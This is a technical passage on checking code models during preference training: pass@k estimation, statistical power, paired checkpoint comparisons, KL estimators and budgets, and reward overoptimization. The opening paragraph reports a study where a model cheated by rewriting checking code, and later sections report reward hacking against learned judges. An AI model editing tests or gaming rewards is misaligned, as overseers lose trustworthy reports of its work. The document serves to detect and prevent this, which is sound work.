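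The sandbox also has to protect the tests from the program. Khalifa and colleagues gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the code that checked the answer in another, and let them edit both. One model was fine-tuned on data in which about 1.2% of the examples contained cheating, then trained with reinforcement learning. It went on to cheat in 96.3% of its answers, nearly always by rewriting the checking code. The sandbox can block this method by keeping the tests in files that the program can't edit.

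A time limit can lower the pass rate even when the model has not got worse. A correct but slow program may pass on an idle machine and fail on a busy one, so the hardware and its load should stay the same for every checkpoint. Chen and colleagues stopped programs after three seconds and separately counted those that failed only because they ran out of time. On one set of interview-level problems, their model's pass rate was 2.64%, and it would have been 5.78% if those programs had counted as passes.

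The sampling settings must stay fixed too. The main one is temperature, which sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before it draws each token. At 1 the model uses its probabilities unchanged, and at 0 it always writes the most likely token. The rate for Khalifa and colleagues' cheating model fell from 96.3% at temperature 0 to 85.0% at temperature 1. Zhang sampled at 0.8 and Li and colleagues at 1.0, while Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 from a 679-million-parameter model at 0.2. A sensible choice is the temperature users will get.

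Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove randomness. Suppose a model's chance of answering true/false questions correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature 0, each chance becomes either 0 or 1. This removes the randomness within each question but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, which resampling can't reduce. Temperature 0 also doesn't make results repeatable in practice. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of coding agents on web projects, 113 of 980 tasks switched between pass and fail across two runs of the same model at temperature 0.

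The prompt, the maximum answer length and the version of the testing software should also be held constant. Zhang used one version of that software throughout and found no disagreements between the scoring code and the official scoring code on 24 programs.

### Counting the programs that pass

Several samples per problem also make it possible to estimate pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled programs passes every test. If $c$ of the $n$ samples for a problem pass, the estimate used by Chen and colleagues is

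$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ samples that contain no passing program. With 8 samples of which 2 pass, there are 70 groups of four, and 15 of them contain only failures, so pass@4 is $1 - 15/70 \approx 0.79$. The formula is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. The shortcut $1-(1-c/n)^k$ gives only 0.68 here, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. For $k=1$, both formulas reduce to $c/n$.

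Pass@k is worth tracking alongside pass@1 because preference optimization tends to concentrate a model's output on fewer kinds of program. Pass@1 can then hold steady while the model gets worse at solving hard problems on later attempts. Li and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with two different rewards. The version with the slightly higher pass@1 (40.9% against 40.6%) had the lower pass@16 (55.6% against 57.6%).

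One of those two rewards is given only when a program passes every test, and the other is the fraction of tests passed. The held-out check can be scored either way. The fraction varies less by chance and registers progress on problems that the model never fully solves, but it brought no reliable improvement when Li and colleagues used it as a reward. With GRPO, the fractional reward gave a pass@1 0.3 points higher than the all-or-nothing reward on the 7-billion-parameter model, 2.2 points lower on Qwen3-4B and about the same on Qwen2.5-7B.

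Li and colleagues traced the problem to the fraction of tests passed, which can be higher for a program with an unsuitable method than for one that needs only a small repair. In one example, the task was to compute a matrix in which each entry is the product of all the other entries in a grid, modulo 12345. A brute-force program multiplied all the entries into one enormous number, then divided by each entry. It passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, although its method could never work on large grids. Another program had a more useful approach but passed fewer tests because of a logical error. To find out how common this is, Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which every sampled program failed at least one test, and asked a strong language model to compare the failed programs with a working solution. For 318 of the problems, the failed programs included both some that needed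 only small repairs and some with an unsuitable approach. In 116 of those (36.5%), the best unsuitable program passed more tests than the best repairable one.

The fraction of tests passed can rise because the model is moving towards programs that nobody can repair. This fraction also depends on how the test writer distributed the tests, since a function that always returns "false" may pass half of them. The held-out check should count only programs that pass every test, which is also what a user needs. A full pass shows that a program is correct only if the tests are thorough enough, which is a separate problem.

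### Readings that help to explain a fall

When pass@1 drops, a few other measurements of the same programs can help identify the cause. One is the compile rate, which for Python is the share of answers that parse. If it falls along with pass@1, the problem may be trivial, such as the model starting to put explanations inside the code block. If it stays level, the programs run but do the wrong thing.

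The check should also track response length. If the reward model gives thorough explanations higher scores, training can lengthen the answers until they hit the maximum length, and a program that stops halfway fails every test. Zhang capped training answers at 640 tokens, for example, which leaves little room for a long introduction. By counting truncated answers separately, a developer can tell whether the model has lost skill or only run out of space. A sudden increase in length can also be a sign of a collapse like the one in the SkyworkRM run.

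Separating results by difficulty and programming language can reveal a loss that doesn't show in the average, as with AceCodeRM. If the preference data consist of Python programs, a decline may appear first in other languages. But smaller groups have noisier pass rates, so a fall in one of ten subgroups is a reason to look at the programs but rarely enough by itself to justify stopping.

### How large a fall has to be

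The measured pass@1 would differ with another set of problems of the same kind, and also if the model wrote new programs for the same problems. With $N$ problems and $K$ samples for each, its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{N}\left(V_{\text{between}} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{K}\right)$$

Here $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the true pass probability across problems, and $V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of a single result on a fixed problem, averaged over problems. For a problem with pass probability $p$, the variance of a single result is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p=0.5$ and zero when the model always passes or always fails. The square root of the expression is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured pass rate and the true one. Adding problems shrinks both terms, while adding samples per problem shrinks only the second.

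With one sample per problem, the two terms simply add up to $p(1-p)$ for the overall pass rate $p$. Suppose a check has 500 problems and pass@1 falls from 36% to 28%, the largest fall that DeepSeek's plot of its helpfulness run allows. The standard errors are

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.36\times 0.64}{500}} \approx 0.021, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.28\times 0.72}{500}} \approx 0.020$$

If the developer treats the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, about 0.029. The eight-point fall is then about 2.7 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 1% of the time.

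Smaller falls are much harder to detect. The number of problems needed to find a fall of size $\delta$ is

$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, V}{\delta^2}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the difference on a single problem. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning that the check finds a real fall of this size four times out of five. For a fall from 36% to 34%, $V$ is about 0.455 and $N$ comes to about 8,900. HumanEval has 164 problems, and SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software issues, has 500.

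### Comparing checkpoints on the same problems

Treating the checkpoints as independent wastes information. Both face the same problems, and the ones that are hard for the fourth checkpoint are mostly hard for the fifth. A paired comparison takes the difference in pass rate on each problem and averages those differences, so a problem's difficulty cancels out. The standard error becomes

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(V_{\text{change}} + \frac{V_{\text{within},A}}{K} + \frac{V_{\text{within},B}}{K}\right)}$$

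where $A$ and $B$ are the two checkpoints and $V_{\text{change}}$ is the variance, across problems, of the true change in pass probability. If that is 0.01, the changes on individual problems typically lie about ten points above or below the average change. With a within-problem variance of 0.10 at both checkpoints, 500 problems and 8 samples each,

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.01 + 0.0125 + 0.0125}{500}} \approx 0.0084$$

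or about 0.8 percentage points. Finding a two-point fall with 80% power now takes about 690 problems instead of 8,900. The table shows how much pairing and resampling each contribute, for 500 problems and pass rates around 35%.

| Comparison | Samples per problem | Standard error (points) | Smallest fall found with 80% power (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 3.0 | 8.5 |
| Independent | 8 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
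| Paired | 1 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| Paired | 8 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Paired | 16 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Paired | 32 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

Resampling does little without pairing, because the differences between problems remain, and pairing alone helps only moderately. For a total of 4,000 programs, 4,000 problems with one sample each would be slightly better than 500 problems with eight samples each (0.7 points against 0.8), but good problems with good tests are much scarcer than samples.

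The values of 0.10 and 0.01 are illustrative, but published measurements suggest that they are reasonable. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked, and standard deviations were above 1.5 points even at temperature 0. Over 500 tasks, a standard deviation of 1.5 points corresponds to a within-problem variance of about 0.11.

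*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured the variance of true change for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. On SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from the choice of problems was about a sixth of the standard error from random variation in the answers. If the within-problem variance is 0.10, the variance of true change is about 0.006. Unrelated models differ more in which problems they solve. In one of Miller's examples, where the correlation between two models' scores is only 0.5, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions even with no randomness in the answers.

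The developer can analyse a finished check without knowing any of these variances in advance. Subtracting the two pass rates for each problem, then dividing the standard deviation of the 500 differences by $\sqrt{500}$, gives the standard error of the mean difference. A common mistake is to treat the 4,000 programs as independent results. For a single checkpoint at 36%, this gives a standard error of 0.76 points, but the correct figure is about 1.7 if the within-problem variance is 0.10.

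Related problems cause a similar error. If the set contains each problem in Python, Java and C++, the three results tend to rise and fall together, so they carry less information than results from three unrelated problems. A clustered standard error corrects for this by treating each family of related problems as the independent unit. Miller found that this correction raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points on a mathematics benchmark that repeats the same questions in many languages.

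The number of problems limits how small a decline a date-based split can detect. Under the assumptions above, with eight samples per problem, the standard error is about 1.4 points on the 175 new LiveCodeBench problems and 2.9 on the 41 Codeforces problems. A developer may do best to use a large, older set to look for small declines and a small, recent one to check that the large set isn't badly contaminated.

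### Noise between checkpoints and in the check itself

A paired comparison tests whether two checkpoints differ in their ability to solve problems of this kind. A difference doesn't necessarily mean the run has started to decline, because each update also changes the model somewhat at random. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured this random variation in pretraining. Over the last 30 checkpoints of its one-billion-parameter models, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged over 1.7 points. This variation closely tracked the variation between models trained from different random starting points, so a developer can estimate the noise from neighbouring checkpoints of one run without repeating the run. The estimate needs more caution in preference optimization, because a real trend also makes neighbouring checkpoints differ.

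Averaging neighbouring checkpoints reduces this noise. In Wang's comparison of two training runs, the gap between them was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per problem, which is too small to rule out chance. After averaging over five consecutive checkpoints, the gap was 3.5 standard errors. Averaging also delays detection of a decline, because when the pass rate first falls, four of the five checkpoints in the average are from before the fall.

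Wang also warns that a training curve can look more certain than it is, because all its points come from the same problems. Even a perfectly smooth decline could be specific to those problems. This also affects estimates of how many runs are needed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, which found that detecting a two-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs of every task, and a one-point gain about 36. The sample-size formula gives almost exactly those numbers if the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points and the uncertainty from the choice of tasks is ignored. The estimates are therefore right for measuring gains on those 500 tasks, but somewhat low for drawing conclusions about other tasks.

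Published error bars tend to be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. As a safeguard, the same paper uses a null test, which compares two sets of samples from the same model and also works well for code. For the 500-problem check, the developer would run one checkpoint twice. The true change is zero, so the standard error is about 0.7 points, and a difference of more than 1.4 points should appear only about one time in twenty. If it happens more often, something in the set-up is adding noise, perhaps an overloaded machine or a test that depends on the current date.

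Software can do most of these calculations. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that computes clustered standard errors, estimates how many problems a comparison needs and corrects for multiple comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired method to more than two models, so a developer can compare ten checkpoints in a single analysis.

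### What the check costs

With 500 problems and 8 samples each, the model writes 4,000 programs per checkpoint. In the reinforcement learning runs of Li and colleagues, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 64 problems at every step, or 1,024 programs, and training lasted 768 steps. One check therefore requires about as many programs as four training steps, with no parameter updates. Checking at the start and after every 100 steps would mean eight checks and 32,000 programs, about 4% of the number written during training.

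Running the tests adds little time. Even if all 4,000 programs ran until a three-second limit, the tests would take 3 hours and 20 minutes on one processor or two minutes on a hundred.

With DPO, the check takes a larger share of the compute, because it may be the only time the model generates anything. It still takes little compute for short programs, since 4,000 programs of 500 tokens each come to 2 million tokens. If the model reasons for 10,000 tokens before each answer, the reasoning alone comes to 40 million tokens, and the developer may prefer fewer samples or less frequent checks.

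Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a two-point change on the agent tasks in SWE-bench Verified takes 4,500 runs per checkpoint. In each run, the agent may read files, edit code and execute tests many times. A developer on a limited budget could check short problems at every checkpoint and save the agent tasks for the few checkpoints still under consideration.

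## KL budgets and what they limit

A KL budget limits how far training may move a model from its reference model. Developers like KL budgets because they can measure KL at every training step from answers the model is already writing, while measuring pass@1 requires generating and running thousands of extra programs. But models at the same KL from the reference can write better code than it does, worse code, or code that differs only in its comments.

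### A penalty, a target and a meter

The penalty in the RLHF objective subtracts $\beta$ points of reward for each nat of KL divergence from the reference model, but it does not fix the final divergence. In the earlier example of the loop and the recursive function, a one-point lead in reward with $\beta = 0.5$ raised the loop's probability from 50% to 88%, a divergence of 0.33 nats. If someone rescales the reward model so that the lead is two points, the same $\beta$ raises the probability to 98%, a divergence of 0.60 nats. Keeping the divergence at 0.33 nats would require $\beta = 1$.

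GRPO in its usual form divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, so the KL penalty per nat, measured in raw score, is $\beta$ times that standard deviation. If the standard deviation in a typical group falls from 2 points early in training to 0.5 later, this penalty falls to a quarter of its earlier size even though $\beta$ is unchanged.

A KL target fixes the distance from the reference model and lets the penalty coefficient $\beta$ vary. After each batch, a simple controller compares the measured KL with the target, then raises $\beta$ by a percent or two if the model is too far away and lowers it if the model is too close. A hard limit rejects any update that would exceed it. In theory, the best policy within a given number of nats is also the best policy for some value of $\beta$, so the practical difference is whether the developer has to choose the distance or $\beta$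 in advance.

When KL is used as a meter, the developer logs it and stops the run at a chosen value. The measurement doesn't change the training updates, and the objective may have no KL penalty.

### Estimating KL from samples

The simplest estimate, K1, described earlier, is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over sampled answers. For a whole program, this log-ratio is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. K1 is right on average, but a small batch can give a negative estimate, even though the true KL is never negative. When training has raised the loop's probability from 50% to 90%, for example, the true KL is 0.368. Each sampled loop contributes 0.588 and each recursive function −1.609, so a batch of ten has a negative average if it contains three or more recursive functions. This happens in about 7% of batches.

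Many training libraries use another estimate, K3, which is never negative:

$$\mathrm{K3} = \rho - 1 - \log \rho, \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

K3 is also right on average, and developers often prefer it because it tends to vary less. But Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that K3 isn't guaranteed to vary less, and that its variance can be unbounded. The variance gets very large when the trained model almost never writes answers that the reference model writes often. Suppose training raises the loop from 50% to 99.99% of answers. The true KL is 0.69, but each loop contributes only 0.19 to K3. The rest comes from the one sample in 10,000 that isn't a loop, which contributes about 4,990. K3 would therefore be 0.19 in almost every batch, while K1 would be 0.69.

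Amini and colleagues suggest calculating the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at each token of a sampled answer, instead of using only the sampled token. This is possible because both models compute probabilities for every possible next token. The sum over the answer is still right on average, and its variance is never higher than K1's. In tests on a GPT-2 model trained to write positive movie reviews, this method gave the most stable estimates of those they compared.

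*On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026) shows that rounding error, which is separate from sampling error, can swamp a KL estimate when the two models are almost identical, as they are at the start of training. Low-precision arithmetic makes this worse. The paper's examples isolate the arithmetic and include no training runs. Rounding is unlikely to matter for a budget of several nats, but it is a reason to distrust very small KL readings.

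Units probably cause more confusion, because some software reports KL per answer and some reports it per token. For a 500-token program, 20 nats per answer is 0.04 nats per token. If answers double in length while the drift per token stays the same, the KL per answer doubles to 40 nats, so a per-answer budget becomes stricter as answers grow.

### An accurate estimate with a faulty penalty

A KL estimate that is right on average can still fail as a penalty, depending on where the training code uses it. The code can either subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss that it differentiates. If it adds the estimate to the loss, the gradient omits the effect of the parameters on which answers the model samples. For K1, the remaining gradient averages to zero, so the penalty contributes only noise, however large $\beta$ is. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) and *Future-KL Regularized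 GRPO* (2026) both derive this result. They also show that K2, half the squared log-ratio, gives the right gradient even though its value is wrong.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested how training is affected by the choice of KL estimator and by whether it goes in the reward or the loss. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. K1 in the loss made several runs unstable. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at all four values of $\beta$ they tried, from 0.05 to 1. K3 in the loss, the version that GRPO popularized, trained stably even though its gradient isn't that of the intended KL. K1 in the reward, which has the correct gradient, did best. On Qwen2.5-7B with $\beta = 0.05$, its relative improvement over K3 in the loss was about 6% on mathematics and 19% on three science subjects.

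A value of $\beta$ copied from another project means little unless you know which KL estimator that project used and where the code applied it. Shah and colleagues got higher scores with smaller values of $\beta$ in both of their stable set-ups. This is weak evidence about learned rewards, because they rewarded verified answers, so there was no flawed reward model for the penalty to guard against.

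### How quality depends on distance

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure carefully how far a model can move before a learned reward stops helping. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies, trained on 90,000 labeled pairs, ranged from 3 million to 3 billion. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy using reinforcement learning with PPO and best-of-$n$ sampling. The main PPO experiments had no KL penalty. Best-of-$n$ sampling leaves the model unchanged, draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

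They wrote their formulas in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. With the starting model's gold reward set to zero, the fits were

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} \log d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}} - \beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\, d)$$

The coefficients describe curves fitted after the fact. Despite the shared symbol, $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ and $\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}$ are unrelated to the penalty weight $\beta$ that a developer chooses.

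Setting the derivative to zero gives the distance at which gold reward peaks. For reinforcement learning,

$$\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log d - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\,\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}/\beta_{\mathrm{RL}} - 1}$$

With illustrative values of $\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} = 1$ and $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}} = 0.4$, the gold reward peaks at 1.79 when $d^* = e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$, a KL divergence of about 20 nats. The curve is fairly flat near the peak. The model has 95% of the maximum gain at 10 nats and 92% at 40 nats. The gain falls to zero at about 148 nats.

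For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d^* = \alpha_{\mathrm{bon}}/(2\beta_{\mathrm{bon}})$. With $\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}} = 1$ and $\beta_{\mathrm{bon}} = 0.25$, $d^*$ is 2, which is a KL of $(d^*)^2 = 4$ nats. The KL of best-of-$n$ is exactly $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so 4 nats corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers.

Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-$n$ after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats of KL divergence, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. They did not test their formula for reinforcement learning this way, and they warn that it probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

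With better reward models, the peak came at a higher KL. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}$ was about the same for every proxy reward model, while $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ fell as the proxies got larger. In the worked example, lowering $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 nats to 41. Language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL when trained against the same proxy. How far a developer can optimize before reaching the peak therefore seems to depend mostly on the reward model.

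### What a penalty adds to stopping early

Gao and colleagues also tried several KL penalty weights, using a language model and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold reward depended only on the model's KL distance from its starting point. A penalized run that settled at 10 nats had no higher gold reward than an unpenalized run had when it passed 10 nats, so the penalty in effect worked like early stopping. It did raise the proxy reward at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold rewards. Gao and colleagues caution that this result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters".

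The result has held up in at least one newer setting. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3-14B to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the smaller judge's scores with GRPO, using KL penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Reward hacking occurred at every weight, with the gold score falling late in training.

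Liu and colleagues ran this sweep with one judge, one language model and general instructions rather than code. A weight well above 0.1 would presumably have kept the model near its starting point and prevented most of the possible improvement. But a developer who copies a weight of 0.01 from other projects has no good reason to think the run is safe. The penalty is mainly a convenience, because a run that settles at a safe distance needs less monitoring than one that keeps moving.

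### Overoptimization in DPO and its relatives

DPO has its own $\beta$, which controls how strongly the loss ties the model to the reference, but nothing in the training measures the distance between them directly. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with SLiC and IPO. All three losses depend on $m$, the implicit reward margin between the preferred and the rejected answer. The DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(m)$, keeps falling as the margin grows, so it always favors a wider one. SLiC uses $\max(0, 1-m)$, which stops favoring a wider margin once $m$ reaches 1. IPO uses $(m-1)^2$, which also penalizes margins above 1.

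They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with seven values of $\beta$ for each method and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. For all three methods, quality rose and then fell with distance. The early peak mentioned before, after about a quarter of the data, came from the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with loose budgets. They measured only a few checkpoints within the single pass over the data, so the true peak could have come even earlier.

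IPO stayed closer to the reference at the same $\beta$ and declined less, with little or no drop at the largest size. SLiC behaved much like DPO, which suggests that capping the margin the loss rewards isn't enough to prevent a decline. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference and began to decline almost immediately.

The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well. The evidence supports a hump-shaped curve when quality is plotted against $d$, but it isn't enough to determine the curve's exact shape.

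After controlling for model size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy in picking the preferred answer was usefully related to summary quality, so neither helped find the peak. This casts doubt on choosing a checkpoint by validation loss, as the CodeDPO runs did.

Later studies of code support the mechanism more than the timing. Yin and colleagues saw preferred programs lose probability along with rejected ones, but Ling-Coder-Lite's standard benchmark scores barely changed over two full passes through its data. The quarter-epoch figure is therefore a reason to start checking early, but a poor rule for when to stop training on code.

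DPO also lets developers estimate a KL divergence without generating any answers, because training already computes the log-probabilities they need. If supervised fine-tuning taught the reference model to write the preferred answers, the average fall in their log-probability approximates the KL with the two models swapped, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$. Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and then fall in performance when they plotted it against the square root of this estimate. Performance improved while the probability of preferred answers fell somewhat, and declined only when that probability fell further.

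### Why a budget does not carry over between methods

In the worked examples, reinforcement learning did best at a KL distance of 20 nats, while best-of-$n$ would lose its entire gain by 16 nats. These numbers are invented, but Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-$n$, both to improve a model and to damage it.

Best-of-$n$ only picks among answers that the starting model would write, and its KL grows with the logarithm of $n$. In reinforcement learning, every step builds on the last, and without a penalty KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Much of the resulting change in the model can be irrelevant to the reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward rather than against KL, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

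A developer also has to find the budget again after switching from DPO to IPO, which gives different KL distances at the same $\beta$, or after changing the reward model, which moves the peak.

### Small distances and large changes

KL adds up changes in probability whether or not they affect the program's behavior. Suppose a model adds a comment before each of 40 lines, where the reference would have done so 10% of the time. Each comment adds $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats, so the 40 comments add about 92 nats without changing what the program does.

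Now suppose that the correctness of a program depends on choosing `<` over `<=`. The reference chooses correctly 95% of the time, and training reverses this to 5%. The cost is

$$0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 2.65$$

nats. If this happens on one problem in ten, average KL rises by only 0.27 while pass@1 falls by nine percentage points. Gao and colleagues make the general point that a very small but well-aimed change can alter a model's behavior substantially within a small budget.

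A small KL gives only a weak guarantee about pass@1. By Pinsker's inequality, pass@1 can't change by more than $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. To rule out a fall of more than two percentage points, the developer would have to keep the KL on the coding problems below 0.0008 nats, which would prevent almost any useful training. At 2 nats or more, the bound is at least 1, so it doesn't limit the change in pass@1 at all.

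The logged KL is an average over the training prompts, so in a run that trains mostly on chat, it mostly describes chat answers. KL on coding prompts may be higher or lower, and the developer has to measure it separately.

### Rare answers with very high rewards

The examples so far have involved common answers. A separate argument about rare answers shows that, for some reward models, no KL penalty is strong enough in principle.

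Let $q(t)$ be the probability that the reference model writes an answer with a reward above $t$. Suppose the trained model writes such answers with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward rises by about $\varepsilon t$, and its KL from the reference model is at most $\varepsilon \ln(1/q(t))$.

If very high rewards are exponentially rare, so that $q(t) = e^{-t}$, the KL divergence is about $\varepsilon t$ for large $t$. Each extra point of average reward adds about one nat, so the penalty can hold the model back. But with a heavy tail, where extreme rewards are much less rare, the KL divergence hardly grows as $t$ increases. If $q(t) = 1/t^2$, $t$ is one million and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, average reward rises by about 1,000 points for less than 0.03 nats. Larger values of $t$ allow an even higher reward at an even smaller KL divergence, so for any fixed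 $\beta$ the reward gain eventually outweighs the penalty.

If those extreme scores come from errors in the reward model, real quality doesn't improve. The proxy reward would be enormous and the KL tiny, while 99.9% of the answers would be no better than before. Gao and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of quality and both follow normal distributions, real quality keeps rising with the proxy, only more slowly. Their own curves turned down, so those conditions can't all have held for their reward models. The errors weren't necessarily heavy-tailed, though, since a reward model can also fail on answers unlike those it was trained on.

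A judge that scores from 0 to 9 can't have a heavy tail in this sense, but its rare errors can still do harm. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a model that writes good answers except for a small share of bad ones, which the judge mistakenly scores higher by some margin. Suppose the bad share is one in a thousand and the margin is one point. A sample of 500 answers from the original model has a 61% chance of containing no bad ones, in which case the judge looks accurate. With a KL penalty weight of 0.5, the optimal policy writes bad answers 0.7% of the time. With a weight of 0.2 the share is 13%, and with 0.1 it is 96%, at a KL divergence of only 6.4 nats from the original model.

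These figures are for training that reaches the exact optimum, which a real run may not. Even so, the jump between 0.2 and 0.1 shows why testing a reward model on the reference model's answers and then relying on a penalty is risky. Dandapanthula and colleagues recommend collecting expert labels on the kinds of answers that optimization against the judge would favor. A held-out check on code does something similar, because it tests programs from the trained checkpoint, where overrated programs are no longer rare.

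### Replacing the reference model

All of this assumes a fixed reference model. In the first reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps and used a KL coefficient of 0.001. It did the same for R1-Zero, which trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 such periods.

The penalty then limits how far the model moves within each period, not how far it moves overall. Suppose each of the 26 periods adds one nat. Gao and colleagues found that $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps in their runs. If distances add up that way here, the model ends at $d = 26$, which is $26^2 = 676$ nats from where it began, not 26. The logged KL would return to zero every 400 steps and never exceed one nat, so it may reveal little about the total movement. This is an illustration, not an estimate for R1-Zero.

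Regularly replacing the reference model makes sense for a long run that is still improving, because a fixed reference would increasingly restrict it. R1-Zero's rule-based rewards also made moving far from the original reference less dangerous than it would be with a learned reward. Shah and colleagues note that regular replacement can close the performance gap between training with and without a KL penalty. *EMA Policy Gradient* instead uses a moving average of the model as the reference, which avoids sudden jumps.

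Replacing the reference model doesn't correct the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues calculate that repeated rounds of RLHF could raise the final gold reward, but only if each round trains a new reward model on fresh data. With a new reference and the old reward model, training can move further in the same direction. A developer who replaces the reference should therefore keep a frozen copy of the original and measure the total distance from it.

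### Setting a budget for code

Developers can't rely on any published number of nats, so they have to find their KL budget by experiment. They continue a few pilot runs past the point where quality declines, plot pass@1 against $d$, and read the budget off the plot.

The programs sampled for the held-out check can also be used to measure KL. If each checkpoint writes 4,000 programs, the developer can compute the exact KL between the next-token distributions of the checkpoint and the frozen original at every token, then sum it over each program. The programming problems should come from the stopping set. Both models have to use the same temperature, and comparing the original with itself should give zero.

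The pilots should use the same reward model, preference data and training method as the final run. A smaller language model would save money, and Gao and colleagues' results suggest that in reinforcement learning it might peak at a similar KL. For DPO this looks unsafe, because the smallest model in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments declined much sooner than the larger ones. Two or three pilots with different penalty weights are more useful than one, since they show whether distance alone predicts the pass rate. If $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, checkpoints saved at equal step intervals will be about evenly spaced on the plot.

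Here is an invented example with two pilots on 500 problems. The second has a stronger penalty and settles at $d = 4$.

| $d$ | KL (nats) | Pass@1, weak penalty (%) | Pass@1, stronger penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 44.1 | 43.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 46.0 | 46.3 |
| 3 | 9 | 47.0 | 46.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 46.4 | 46.9 |
| 5 | 25 | 44.8 | – |
| 6 | 36 | 42.1 | – |

With a standard error of about 0.8 points for a paired comparison, the two columns are indistinguishable at every distance. The penalty seems only to have slowed the model's movement away from its starting point, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, so a budget in nats makes sense here. If the columns had clearly differed, the developer would have to choose the penalty weight and the budget together.

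The data can't separate $d = 3$ from $d = 4$ either. Nine nats is the better choice, because the extra distance brings no measurable improvement and moves the model closer to the decline. Fitting a smooth curve through the points can reduce the noise, and a quadratic in $d$ is probably good enough. But the developer shouldn't use the fit to guess where a peak lies beyond the last checkpoint. In the earlier example, changing one coefficient from 0.4 to 0.35 doubled the KL at the peak, and a short pilot could easily produce an error of that size.

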